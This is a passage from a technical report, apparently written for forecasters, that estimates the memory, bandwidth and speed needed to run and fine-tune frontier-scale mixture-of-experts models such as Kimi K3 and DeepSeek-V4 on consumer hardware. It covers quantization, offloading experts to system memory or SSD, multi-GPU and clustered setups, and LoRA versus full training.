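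*Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) compares two ways of compressing Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B to the same size. The model averaged 72.7% at 16 bits. At an average of 2 bits per expert weight, it scored 58.7% with uniform rounding and 62.6% when the more sensitive experts got extra bits. The mixed version scored 68.4% at an average of 2.5 bits. *GEMQ* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the smaller DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which fell from 64.2% to 60.7% at 2.5 bits and 53.8% at 2 bits.

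These gains make DeepSeek-R1's 85.0% at 2.7 bits look unusually good. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, produced that version with mixed precision. The gap between it and the V3 version is too wide to attribute to mixed precision alone, since R1 is also a reasoning model and the two versions started from different weights.

Better ways of representing the weights also help. *Beyond 4 bits* describes a 2-bit method that replaces fixed levels with a learned table of values and retains 90% of the 16-bit model's accuracy on question answering. But average scores can hide a severe loss of a particular skill. *Any-Rate* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B scored 41% on grade-school mathematics with an existing 3-bit method. With the paper's own method, the best of those it compares at 2 bits on average, the model scored 25% on the same test at 2.5 bits and 4% at 2 bits.

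For frontier-scale models, most of the evidence comes from the people who publish the compressed files. One of these publishers, 6block, measured V4 Pro's perplexity on a short sample. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts ordinary text, and lower is better. It rose only from 1.62 at 3.9 bits per weight to 1.76 at 3.0, then jumped to 3.70 at 1.9. A file between 3.0 and 1.9 bits scored 21.7, far worse than smaller files, so 6block did not publish it.

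Compressors often advertise how often the compressed model's most likely next token matches the original's. For Unsloth's "1-bit" Kimi K3, the figure is 78.9%. Unsloth's *Dynamic 3.0 GGUFs* explains a weakness in this measure: an answer contains many tokens, and each mismatch can change what follows. In Unsloth's tests, a heavily compressed Qwen3.8-27B matched the original on 77% of single tokens but only about 8% of 32-token runs. Unsloth warned that such versions loop, return empty answers and fail at using software tools.

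In November 2026 Unsloth released an improved method, and its 1-bit version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 65.8% on DeepSWE, a programming test, and 69.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. These scores are high enough to be useful, and Unsloth had earlier advised against using such heavily compressed models for these tasks. Unsloth ran the tests itself, and the scores alone don't show how much performance was lost to compression. Still, they are a good reason not to treat 3 bits as a permanent limit.

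Rounding each weight of a trained model to a single bit ruins its performance. In *All for 1-Bit* (2026), this lowered Llama 3 8B's average score from 72.5% to 25.8%. Two methods built for 1-bit compression, BiLLM and ARB-LLM, scored 35.4% and 46.2%, but they used 2.9 and 2.5 bits per weight once their extra data is included.

Training from the start with very few levels works much better. In Microsoft's BitNet b1.58, each weight is −1, 0 or 1, and so carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma et al., 2025) describes a model of this kind with 2 billion parameters. It averaged 54.2% across the report's tests, against 55.2% for the 16-bit Qwen2.5 1.5B, and its main weights need about 0.4 GB, compared with 2.6 GB for Qwen's. The result is promising, but the model is more than a thousand times smaller than Kimi K3, and applying the method to an existing model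 requires a great deal of new training.

### Removing experts

Another way to shrink a mixture-of-experts model is to delete some of its experts. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby and colleagues (2025) ranked experts by how much they contributed on sample text and deleted the lowest-ranked. Removing half of the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 barely changed results on code generation and tool use. Experts that contribute little to programming may still matter for other subjects, so this is better evidence that deletion can produce a specialised coding model than that it can produce a smaller copy of the whole original. For the fixed-model question, a forecaster has to decide whether a model with half its experts missing still counts as the original model.

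### A limited gain for forecasts

The table applies these bit widths to Kimi K3. The sizes of the two compressed versions come from Unsloth, and the first and last rows are calculated. The final column counts only the memory for weights.

| Version of Kimi K3 | Bits per weight | Size | RTX 5090 cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical 16-bit version | 16 | 5,600 GB | 175 |
| As published | 4.5 | 1,560 GB | 49 |
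| Unsloth "2-bit", about 90% next-token agreement | 2.5 | 861 GB | 27 |
| Unsloth "1-bit", 78.9% agreement | 1.7 | 594 GB | 19 |
| Exactly one bit per weight | 1 | 350 GB | 11 |

Moonshot has already gone from 16 bits per weight to 4, which divided the memory needed by almost four. Going from 4 bits to 2 can at most halve it. Even a perfect 1-bit method would leave Kimi K3 needing eleven times the memory of the top gaming card. The "2-bit" versions are more useful to people with servers. For example, QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* fits on one machine with eight H200 data-centre processors.

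Turning past compression into a yearly rate would therefore be a mistake. If a forecaster treated the move from 16 to 4 bits per weight as two halvings in three years and extended the trend from August 2025, when gpt-oss-120b came out at 4 bits, they would predict 1 bit in August 2028 and a quarter of a bit in August 2031, which is far below anything in the measurements above. A method could store less than one bit per weight by deleting some weights or having many share a code, but it would have to discard most of what distinguishes one weight from another.

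Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, assumes efficiency gains of 30% a year in the bytes a computer reads for each token. This figure is not a forecast of bits per weight, because the gains can also come from designs with fewer active parameters or smaller caches. If bytes per weight alone fell by 30% a year, a 4.25-bit model would reach about 1 bit per weight after four years. Matsuoka treats a slowdown to 15% a year as the strongest counterargument to that report's thesis, partly because cache compression is already close to its theoretical limit.

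Forecasters can easily count the savings from quantization twice. The often-quoted fourfold cut in memory is relative to a 16-bit version, which for Kimi K3 is hypothetical, and the model's 1,560 GB size already reflects that cut. Dividing by four again gives 390 GB, or only 1.1 bits per weight. The same limit applies to fine-tuning, where adapter training often keeps the original weights at 4 bits.

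Compressing a model to fewer bits weakens it, and forecasts have to account for that loss. Hugging Face ranks DeepSeek V4 Flash as the best open model for a laptop with 128 GB of memory, using an 81 GB version with 2-bit experts. But its score of 47 is for the full-precision model on a server, and the runner-up, Qwen3.6 27B at 4 bits, has 46. Hugging Face estimates that 4-bit compression lowers a score by one to three points and expects the 2-bit mix to lose slightly more, which could easily reverse the order.

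For a frontier-scale model already published at 4 bits, about 0.55 bytes per parameter is a sensible starting point. A forecaster can add a scenario at about 0.3 bytes, stating the loss of quality, and a more speculative one at about 0.2. Each reduction can happen only once, so any further fall in the cost of running the model has to come from cheaper memory, offloading or a smaller model.

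## Running a model that does not fit on the graphics card

A frontier-scale model is still far too big for a gaming card after compression, so a home user has to keep most of the weights in system memory, on disk or on other machines. All three methods already work and differ mainly in speed, which a simple division predicts fairly well.

### The speed limit

On home hardware, reading the weights for each token usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so it sets a ceiling:

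tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Kimi K3.1 Pro's 104 billion active parameters take up about 56 GB at 4 bits. The RTX 5090's bandwidth, the amount of data its memory can deliver each second, is 1.79 TB per second, according to the hardware database TechPowerUp. If the whole model fitted on such a card, it could generate at most 1,790 ÷ 56 = 32 tokens per second, because the card has to read the active parameters for each token.

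System memory is much slower. *FreeToken* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which presents software for running mixture-of-experts models on home machines, puts the peak for ordinary desktops at about 50 GB/s with DDR4 memory and 80–90 GB/s with newer DDR5. Those speeds allow 0.9 tokens per second from DDR4 and about 1.5 from DDR5. Real machines fall short of these peaks. On a DDR5 desktop, the team measured 53.8 GB/s while the processor was running the model's experts, which would give just under one token per second.

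Disks are slower still. Wang and colleagues measured 6.8 GB/s from the solid-state drive (SSD) in their Tideway test machine, enough for one token every eight seconds. Manufacturers advertise about 14 GB/s for their fastest consumer drives, which would cut the time per token to four seconds.

This ceiling applies to a single answer generated one token at a time. A computer that works on several requests together can read a weight once and use it for all of them, so its total output can be higher.

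### Keeping the experts in system memory

Offloading would be far slower if Kimi K3.1 Pro were not a mixture of experts. The computer would have to read 1.5 TB for every token, which would take about 18 seconds from DDR5 memory.

The graphics card can also hold the weights that every token uses, leaving only the experts in slower memory. The dimensions that Moonshot AI publishes for Kimi K3 imply that each expert has three matrices of 3,584 × 3,072 weights, or 33 million weights. The router picks 16 experts in each of 92 layers, so the chosen experts contain about 49 billion parameters and take up 26 GB. The other 55 billion active parameters, including the attention layers, are the same for every token. At 4 bits they need 30 GB, which only just fits on an RTX 5090.

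The table compares the two arrangements for Kimi K3.1 Pro, assuming it has the same dimensions.

| Where the weights are | Bandwidth | All 56 GB read from there | Only the chosen experts read from there, the rest on an RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRAM as fast as an RTX 5090's | 1,790 GB/s | 32 tokens per second | – |
| DDR5 system memory | 80–90 GB/s | 1.4–1.6 tokens per second | about 3 tokens per second |
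| DDR4 system memory | 50 GB/s | 0.9 tokens per second | 1.9 tokens per second |
| Fastest consumer SSD | 14 GB/s | one token every 4 seconds | one every 1.9 seconds |
| SSD in the Tideway machine | 6.8 GB/s | one token every 8 seconds | one every 3.8 seconds |

The system-memory rows are hypothetical for now, because the machine would need about 1.5 TB of memory, several times what an ordinary desktop motherboard accepts. All the figures assume that the user compresses the shared parts of the model to 4 bits, at some risk to quality. Kimi K3's files total 1.56 TB, and the experts take up about 1.45 TB of that. The remaining 110 GB holds the 55 billion shared parameters, which works out to 16 bits each. A user who kept them at 16 bits would have to read about 136 GB per token and could not fit them on one gaming card.

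DeepSeek-V4-Flash is small enough to test directly. With all its experts in system memory, FreeToken generated 22–25 tokens per second on an RTX 5090, 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast as the best rival program. Yang and colleagues ran this test on a rented server restricted to perform like a home PC. When they repeated one coding test on a real desktop with the same card, FreeToken was only 4% slower.

Much of this speed comes from using spare VRAM as a cache for recently used experts. Consecutive tokens often use the same experts, so a card with room for 11% of V4-Flash's experts could supply 61% of the expert reads. A fixed set of experts, as in llama.cpp, supplied 11%.

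For an expert that is missing from the card, the software has two options. It can copy the weights to the card over PCIe, the connection between the card and the rest of the computer, or let the main processor do the calculation where the weights already are. Both options draw on the same system memory. FreeToken measures the speed of each and copies this share of the missing experts:

share copied = PCIe speed ÷ speed at which the processor can work through experts

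On the RTX 5090 desktop, the two speeds were 49.0 and 53.8 GB/s, so the rule sends about 91% of the missing experts to the card. On a laptop with an RTX 4060, the speeds were 11.8 and 47.5 GB/s, so the rule leaves three-quarters of the missing experts to the processor.

In the V4-Flash test, FreeToken reached slightly more than half the speed that memory bandwidth allows. Each token uses 6 of the 256 experts in each layer, which means reading about 3.3 GB of the experts' 140 GB. If 39% of those reads go to system memory at the test server's 77 GB/s and the card reads everything else, the limit is a little over 40 tokens per second. A forecaster who uses the bandwidth formula alone should probably halve the result.

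### Why long prompts are harder

Before the model can answer, the computer has to process the prompt, which it does in chunks of thousands of tokens. A long prompt activates nearly every expert, so almost the entire model has to pass through the graphics card once for each chunk.

For V4-Flash, Yang and colleagues estimate that moving the experts adds two seconds per pass on an RTX 5090 system, five seconds on a desktop with the older PCIe 4.0 connection, and ten or more on many laptops. Good software can avoid some of this delay by loading the next layer while the card processes the current one.

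Kimi K3.1 Pro's experts take up about ten times as many gigabytes. At the 57.6 GB/s that Wang and colleagues measured over PCIe 5.0, one pass would take 25 seconds, even if the PC had enough system memory. A prompt of 32,000 tokens, split into four chunks, would take 100 seconds. If the experts were on the Tideway machine's SSD, the same prompt would take 14 minutes.

Reading the prompt is much faster per token than writing the answer, since a chunk of 8,000 tokens takes about as long to read as 80 tokens take to generate. But the user must wait for the whole prompt to be read before the first word of the answer appears. Larger chunks would reduce the number of passes, but they need more VRAM for intermediate results, which is why Wang and colleagues stopped at 8,000 tokens.

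A PC that generates text at a comfortable speed can still be too slow to run agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps, because they face this delay repeatedly. Each tool they use adds text, and many agents also delete old text to save space, which can force the model to reread thousands of tokens. OpenClaw, an agent for tasks such as email, stops by default after 120 seconds without a response, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stops after about ten minutes. FreeToken's longest wait for a first token was under 44 seconds. Each of the three rivals that could run multi-step tasks took more than 150 seconds at least once, and one took nearly 16 minutes.

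### Tideway: when system memory is also too small

FreeToken is designed for machines that can hold all the experts in system memory. Most gaming PCs have 16–64 GiB, which is too little for V4-Flash's experts. Wang and colleagues designed Tideway for these PCs, with the experts spread across VRAM, system memory and an SSD.

Caches usually discard whatever has gone unused the longest, which works badly for long prompts. The computer runs each chunk of the prompt through the layers in order, and by the time it reaches the last layer it has discarded the first, which the next chunk needs immediately. With 64 GiB of system memory, the PC had room for 44% of V4-Flash's experts, yet the rival programs still read 86–99% of the expert data from the SSD. Tideway locks some experts in memory and passes the rest through a small reserved space, which reduced the SSD's share to 52%.

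While generating an answer, Tideway also avoids keeping two copies of the same expert in memory. If the card needs to drop an expert that has no other copy in memory, Tideway moves it to system memory if there is room, because fetching it again from the SSD would take much longer. Tideway also prepares sequences of operations for the card in advance, so the main processor has less to organise for each token.

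The researchers limited the system memory of their RTX 5090 desktop to between 16 and 128 GiB. They used three models:

- Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, at 16 bits
- Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, at 16 bits
- DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in its original 4-bit format

The researchers compared Tideway with four other systems: llama.cpp, the research systems SSD-LLaMA and FlashMoE, and a version of FreeToken that they had extended to read from an SSD. The code for SSD-LLaMA and FlashMoE was not public, so the researchers wrote their own versions, and the originals may perform better. The tests covered 270 combinations of model, memory limit, prompt length (4,000 to 128,000 tokens) and answer length (128 to 2,000 tokens). The researchers also replayed eight recorded sessions with coding agents.

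On average across the 270 combinations, Tideway completed requests 1.97 times as fast as the fastest rival, producing the first token 2.40 times as fast and later tokens 1.61 times as fast. Its lead was much larger when some experts had to stay on the SSD (1.95–3.18 times as fast) than when they all fitted in VRAM and system memory together (1.13–1.58 times as fast).

The hardware figures allow rough estimates of absolute speed. For a 32,000-token prompt on V4-Flash with 64 GiB of system memory, the SSD alone needs about 43 seconds to deliver Tideway's 52% share, compared with 71–82 seconds for the rivals' shares. V4-Flash would generate at most two tokens per second if the SSD supplied every expert, whereas FreeToken reached 22–25 with everything in system memory. Reducing the memory from 128 to 32 GiB slowed the rival programs' generation by a factor of 1.3 to 7. A sevenfold slowdown would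 leave FreeToken at about three tokens per second, so a typical gaming PC probably generates fewer than ten tokens per second with V4-Flash.

Tideway would help much less with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Better caching can roughly double a PC's speed when a model is somewhat too large for its memory, but an RTX 5090 and 128 GiB of system memory could hold only about 11% of Kimi, so most expert reads would still go to the SSD.

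### Colibrì: running from disk

*Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, July 2026) reported that a program called Colibrì could run GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 25 GB of system memory. The developer built and tested Colibrì on a 12-core laptop without using a graphics card, according to the announcement, *Show HN*.

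The 1.5 TB in the headline is the model's size at 16 bits. Colibrì reads a 4-bit conversion of about 370 GB, according to the conversion's download page, *GLM-5.2*. It keeps about 10 GB of shared weights in memory and reads the chosen experts from disk for each token. Sleeping Robots' *Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri* puts those experts at about 11 GB per token.

Ferreira reports that the laptop, whose drive reads about 1 GB/s, generates 0.05–0.1 tokens per second. The bandwidth formula gives a speed within that range, 0.09 tokens per second, or one every 11 seconds. At that rate, an answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than two days.

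A better drive helps. *GLM 5.2 ds4 gguf*, which describes another program that reads the model from disk, reports about 0.4 tokens per second on a PC with a 16 GB graphics card, 30 GB of system memory and a PCIe 4.0 SSD. SSD-LLaMA, one of Tideway's rivals, runs a trillion-parameter model at more than one token per second on a consumer PC, according to the title of its paper.

Reading experts from disk is hard to speed up because each layer's router works on the previous layer's output, so the computer learns which experts it needs too late to hide the delay of fetching them. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Other Half of the Memory Wall*, trained an extra component to choose each layer's experts one token ahead. Their system uses these predictions in place of the router's choices, so the chosen experts are always ready. It ran a 35-billion-parameter model from an SSD at about 20 tokens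 per second, with at most 3 GiB of active memory. But replacing the router's choices changes the model, and its average score on five tests was a few points below the original's, even after the researchers trained an adapter to recover some of the lost quality. Each frontier-scale model would need similar training, and the result might not count as the same model in a forecast that strictly requires the model to stay unchanged.

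Disk offloading also uses a lot of energy. Kyung, Yun and Ahn (2025) calculated in *SSD Offloading for LLM Mixture-of-Experts Weights Considered Harmful in Energy Efficiency* that keeping experts on an SSD could raise the energy per token to about 12 times that of a system with everything in data-centre VRAM. Fetching experts early hides the delay but saves no energy. Kyung et al. estimate that SSDs would need to use about a tenth as much energy per read for the method to become efficient.

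### Several graphics cards

A second graphics card adds VRAM and another PCIe connection, but software often uses them poorly. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested KTransformers, a popular offloading program, with V4-Flash on one to eight NVIDIA L4s, which are data-centre cards with 24 GB of memory each. KTransformers generated text more slowly with more cards because it fixes in advance which experts the processor handles, and the processor could not keep up.

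Their own program, AdaOffload, splits every expert across all the cards, so each card and each PCIe connection does an equal share of the work. It measures the hardware beforehand, including how much copying and calculation slow each other down, and then keeps adjusting the share of missing experts it copies to the cards. With eight requests at once, it ran at 28.5 tokens per second on one card and 90.8 on eight, about 3.2 times as fast.

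The paper's average speedups, 1.9 to 15.5 times for models of 284 to 753 billion parameters, are a poor guide to the speedup a home user with one conversation open would get. For V4-Flash, AdaOffload was 2.47 times as fast as the best rival with eight simultaneous requests but only 1.30 times as fast with one. The tests included no gaming cards. On home motherboards, where two cards often share PCIe capacity, the gain could be smaller.

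Offloading can be useful even when the whole model fits in VRAM. With every V4-Flash expert in VRAM, the eight L4 cards had room for a KV cache of only 124,000 tokens. Moving some experts to system memory made room for 1.1 million.

### Linking several PCs

Several PCs can also share a model, each holding some of its layers. *Cascadia* (Berenbaum, Parij and Venkatachalam, 2026) reports running Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model, on eleven small PCs with 64 GB of memory each. The PCs had Intel processors with built-in graphics and were connected by a standard gigabit network.

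Inkling has 66 layers, so each PC held six. After calculating its layers, a PC sends the result to the next one, and the last PC picks the token and returns it to the first. Each message is only about 25 kilobytes, which takes 0.2 milliseconds on such a network. The weights never move between PCs, so a cheap network is good enough.

A cluster gives a single user more memory but not more bandwidth, because the PCs work on each token one after another. Generating a token requires reading about 27 GB of weights in total. The Intel processor's memory can deliver at most about 154 GB/s, which limits generation to 5.7 tokens per second.

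Berenbaum and colleagues tried to get around this with speculative decoding. The system guesses the next few tokens and sends them through the PCs before the current token is finished, then discards any wrong guesses. Across twelve test prompts sent one at a time, the cluster generated 5.7 tokens per second. The rate rose to 10.2 when they repeated the prompts, largely because the system had already learned many of the phrases. New prompts are the more realistic test, so 5.7 is the better figure for a forecast.

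The cluster is better suited to a group of users. With 88 simultaneous requests, every PC was in use and total output reached 60.3 tokens per second, although each user received only about 0.7.

Each PC set aside about 52 GiB for weights. At that rate, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need 28 PCs, and a single user would get fewer than three tokens per second without successful guesses. Such a cluster uses only consumer hardware, but it would fail the "one machine" condition in many forecasts and exceed most price ceilings.

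### How fast is fast enough

The speed a user needs depends on the task. Ferreira puts real-time use at 20–30 tokens per second. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU–GPU Hybrid Design*, by Wang, Hou and colleagues (a different team from Tideway's), also treats 20 as the minimum for service comparable to a cloud provider's. For coding agents, Yang and colleagues use the median speed of OpenAI's Codex, 33 tokens per second. Much lower speeds are acceptable if nobody is waiting. One commenter on vforno's *Show HN* post about Colibrì reported seeing models that ran at one token per second and were still very useful for overnight projects.

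The formula turns each of these speeds into the bandwidth that Kimi K3.1 Pro would require at 56 GB per token.

| Use | Tokens per second | Bandwidth needed | Time for 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent as fast as Codex | 33 | 1,850 GB/s | 10 minutes |
| Conversation | 20 | 1,120 GB/s | 17 minutes |
| Overnight job | 1 | 56 GB/s | 5.6 hours |
| Demonstration | 0.1 | 5.6 GB/s | 2.3 days |

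If "run" means producing any output at all, the answer to the fixed-model question is already yes. A PC with a 2 TB SSD can store Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the method behind Colibrì would work for it, given software that supports the model. For one token per second, DDR5 memory is roughly fast enough, and the obstacle is fitting and paying for 1.5 TB of it. Reaching 20 tokens per second is much harder, because the machine would need the same 1.5 TB at about 13 times the bandwidth of desktop DDR5.

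A forecast for agents or long documents should also include a limit on the wait for the first token. Wang, Hou and colleagues set this limit at 30 seconds for prompts of more than 12,000 tokens. With chunks of 8,000 tokens, such a prompt needs at least two passes, which take at least 50 seconds in total for Kimi K3.1 Pro over PCIe 5.0. A PC with all the experts in system memory would therefore exceed the limit, however fast that memory was, unless it could use larger chunks or a faster connection.

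For home machines to keep up with the largest open models, their memory capacity has to grow with total parameters and their bandwidth with active parameters. The two parameter counts can grow at different rates. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 3.7% of its parameters for each token, compared with 4.6% for V4-Flash. If developers keep making larger models that use a smaller share of their weights, home machines could become fast enough to run the largest open model long before they have enough memory to hold it.

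## Calculating the memory needed to fine-tune a model

Fine-tuning a model takes more memory than running it, and the difference depends mainly on how many weights the user trains. Training all of them takes about 30 times as much memory as a 4-bit copy of the model, while training an adapter for a large model often takes only 10–30% more memory than running the model.

### What full training stores

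In each training step, the computer runs the model on a batch of sample text and measures the error in its predictions. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate a gradient for every weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. A program called the optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the weights. The memory needed is:

memory = weights + gradients + optimizer state + activations

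The optimizer state is what the optimizer keeps from one step to the next. The most common optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient (*m*) and one of the gradient's square (*v*). Apart from some small corrections, it changes the weight by

−learning rate × *m* ÷ √*v*

so a weight whose gradients keep the same sign moves by roughly the learning rate at each step.

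A typical learning rate for full fine-tuning is around 0.00001, and changes that small are lost when weights are stored in 16 bits. Near 0.05, the values in the usual 16-bit training format are about 0.00024 apart, so adding 0.00001 to a weight of 0.05 leaves it unchanged after rounding. Training programs therefore keep a second copy of each weight at 32 bits, where small changes can add up.

*ZeRO* (2019) counts 16 bytes per parameter in total, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same figure.

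| Item | Bytes per parameter | 32 billion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 64 GB | 5.6 TB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 64 GB | 5.6 TB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 128 GB | 11.2 TB |
| Adam's two averages, 32-bit | 8 | 256 GB | 22.4 TB |
| Total before activations | 16 | 512 GB | 44.8 TB |

The smaller model would need 16 RTX 5090 cards and the larger one 1,400. Measurements support the 16-byte rule. *SlideDP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured about 15 bytes per parameter for its own training program and 21–25 for rival programs. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the minimum at 12 bytes because it leaves out the separate 32-bit copy.

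Activations are the intermediate results of running the model. The computer needs them again when it works backwards through the layers, and the memory they take up grows with the number of tokens in the batch. To save memory, most programs keep only the input to each layer and recalculate the rest when needed. Yang and Wen (2026), in *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU*, estimate that this cuts activation memory by over 80% and adds 30% more computation. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers, each with an input of 5,120 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the saved inputs take up 655 KB per token, or 2.7 GB for a batch of 4,096 tokens.

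### LoRA and QLoRA

LoRA leaves each original weight matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If *W* has *m* rows and *n* columns, *B* has *m* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *n* columns, so the number of trained parameters per matrix is *r* × (*m* + *n*). The number *r*, called the rank, is usually small. Programs also multiply *BA* by a constant. *B* starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training changes *B*.

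Most of the weights in each layer of Qwen2.5-32B are in three matrices of 5,120 × 27,648, or 142 million weights each. At rank 16, an adapter for one of them has 16 × (5,120 + 27,648) = 524,288 parameters, 0.37% as many as the matrix itself. Adapters for all three matrices in all 64 layers add up to 101 million parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, including gradients and optimizer state, they take up 1.6 GB.

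The original weights are now the largest item. Because they stay fixed, they don't need gradients, optimizer state or the precision that lets small changes add up. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, 2023) therefore stores them at 4 bits and trains 16-bit adapters on top. It also compresses the 4-bit format's scaling factors and moves optimizer data to system memory when the card's memory is nearly full. With this method, fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model took 24 hours on one 48 GB card and performed as well as 16-bit fine-tuning.

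The table repeats the two examples with adapters. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it assumes the dimensions of Kimi K3, the published file size of 1.56 TB and a rank-1 adapter for every expert.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 4-bit weights | 17.3 GB | 1,560 GB |
| Trained parameters | 0.1 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Adapter with gradients and optimizer state | 1.6 GB | 26 GB |
| Total before activations | 18.9 GB | 1,586 GB |
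| Full training before activations | 512 GB | 44,800 GB |

For the 32-billion-parameter model, a batch of 4,096 tokens adds 2.7 GB of saved inputs. Allowing another 5 GB for the software and the layer being computed brings the total to about 27 GB, which fits on an RTX 5090. Running the model on a text of the same length takes about 21 GB.

In *FinLoRA* (2024), fine-tuning a 4-bit Llama 3 70B took 42.8 GB, 13% more than its weights alone. The 8-billion-parameter version took 8.3 GB, about twice the size of its weights, because activations and overhead make up a larger share of a small model's total. Activations can also take far more memory than the adapter. *Abstractive summarization from Audio Transcription* (2024) cites a 7-billion-parameter model with 26 MB of adapter weights and 567 MB of gradients for the adapter's inputs.

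### When an adapter is good enough

Cutting memory from 512 GB to 27 GB is less useful if adapters learn worse than full training. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* compared the two on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with adapter ranks from 1 to 512 and the learning rate tuned separately for each case. On small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, adapters of sufficient rank matched full training in both learning per example and final performance.

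This result depended on which layers had adapters. Adapting only the attention layers, as was often done earlier, worked clearly worse even with the same number of trained parameters. Adapting only the other large matrices, including the experts of an MoE model, worked as well as adapting everything. The best learning rate for adapters was about ten times that for full training, so comparing both methods at one rate can make adapters look worse than they are. Very large batches also hurt adapters more than full training.

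Adapters perform worse than full fine-tuning when the data contain more information than the adapter can store. Thinking Machines Lab cites an estimate that a model can store about two bits per parameter, and estimates that typical training text contains roughly one bit of information per token. At those rates, the 101-million-parameter adapter could absorb about 200 million tokens. This is a rough guide, since learning a general skill takes less capacity than memorising a text word for word.

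In part of *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025) went far beyond that limit, training models on about 20 billion tokens of programming and mathematics. Adapters of the usual low ranks learned less than full training but preserved more of what the model could already do. Yang and Wen, citing earlier work, also argue that adapters underperform on demanding specialist tasks. The newer comparison is more relevant for teaching a model a new style, a set of instructions or a modest amount of specialist text. Teaching it a new language may still require full training.

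### Training every weight on a small card

Low-memory optimizers can reduce the 16 bytes per parameter. *M+Adam* (2026) describes an optimizer that trains without a 32-bit copy of the weights. It needs 9 or 10 bytes per parameter, depending on whether each weight takes one byte or two. A 2.8-trillion-parameter model would still need 25–28 TB. Even if an optimizer stored nothing and the program discarded each layer's gradients immediately after use, the 16-bit weights alone would occupy 5.6 TB.

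The other option is to keep the weights and optimizer state in system memory. The GPU receives one layer at a time, runs the whole batch through it, and discards it while the next layer arrives. During the backward pass, the GPU sends each layer's gradients to the CPU, which runs the optimizer.

Offloading slows training much less than it slows generation, because each transfer of weights serves thousands of tokens. At the 26 GB/s that Yuan and colleagues give for PCIe 4.0, the 16-bit weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take 2.5 seconds to reach the card. An RTX 4090 takes nearly a minute to train on a batch of 32,768 tokens, so several such transfers can finish while it computes.

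The batch has to be large enough, however. When Yang and Wen trained a 14-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4090 with 32 texts per batch, the backward pass took 340 milliseconds per layer. Moving the gradients and updating the weights took 220 milliseconds, so both could finish in the background. With 16 texts, the backward pass took only 170 milliseconds, and the card had to wait.

Yang and Wen's program, SlideFormer, can fully train an 8-billion-parameter model on a PC with an RTX 4080 and 128 GB of system memory. They report that a PC with an RTX 4090 and 256 GB can train models of up to 24 billion parameters without slowing down. At 12 bytes per parameter, a model that size would need 288 GB, so the PC probably kept some of the data on an SSD or in a more compact format. With SSDs, the limit rises to 90 billion parameters. Using SSDs cut system memory use by 60–80% but reduced speed by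 30–50%.

MegaTrain, a program by Yuan and colleagues, trained a 14-billion-parameter model at 341 tokens per second on an RTX 3090, a 24 GB card from 2020. They list 104 GB of system memory for this test, but their own minimum of 12 bytes per parameter gives 168 GB, which is the safer figure for a forecast. Moving data between the card and system memory did not harm the results. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0% on a mathematics test after training with MegaTrain and 88.9% after ordinary training.

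The same methods work for models above 100 billion parameters, but they need more than an ordinary PC. MegaTrain trained the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-120b with one H200, a data-centre card with 141 GB of memory, and 1.5 TB of system memory. The largest model in the SlideDP tests on gaming cards had 72 billion parameters. It ran on four RTX 4090s, but the machine also had two server processors and 1 TiB of system memory. At the measured 15 bytes per parameter, the model would fill nearly all of that system memory.

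At that rate, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 43 TB of system memory. SSDs could hold the 32-bit copy and Adam's averages, which take up 33.6 TB. But the computer would have to read and rewrite them at every step, which would take 80 minutes at 14 GB/s, the speed of the fastest consumer drives. Those drives are typically rated for around 600 full rewrites, so a set just large enough for the data would reach its rated lifetime after about 600 steps.

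### Fine-tuning a mixture of experts

When training an MoE model, as when running one, the memory needed depends on total parameters and the speed depends mostly on active parameters. On four H100 data-centre cards, SlideDP trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 44,700 tokens per second. It reached only 23,200 for an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model, which needs less than half the memory but does more arithmetic for each token.

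KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* is the most relevant demonstration for home users. It describes training adapters for DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. The attention layers and their adapters were on two RTX 4090s with 48 GB each, twice the card's standard memory. An Intel Xeon Platinum 8488C server processor did most of the experts' calculations in system memory. Training used about 70 GB of VRAM and 1.2–1.3 TB of system memory, and ran at 40 tokens per second.

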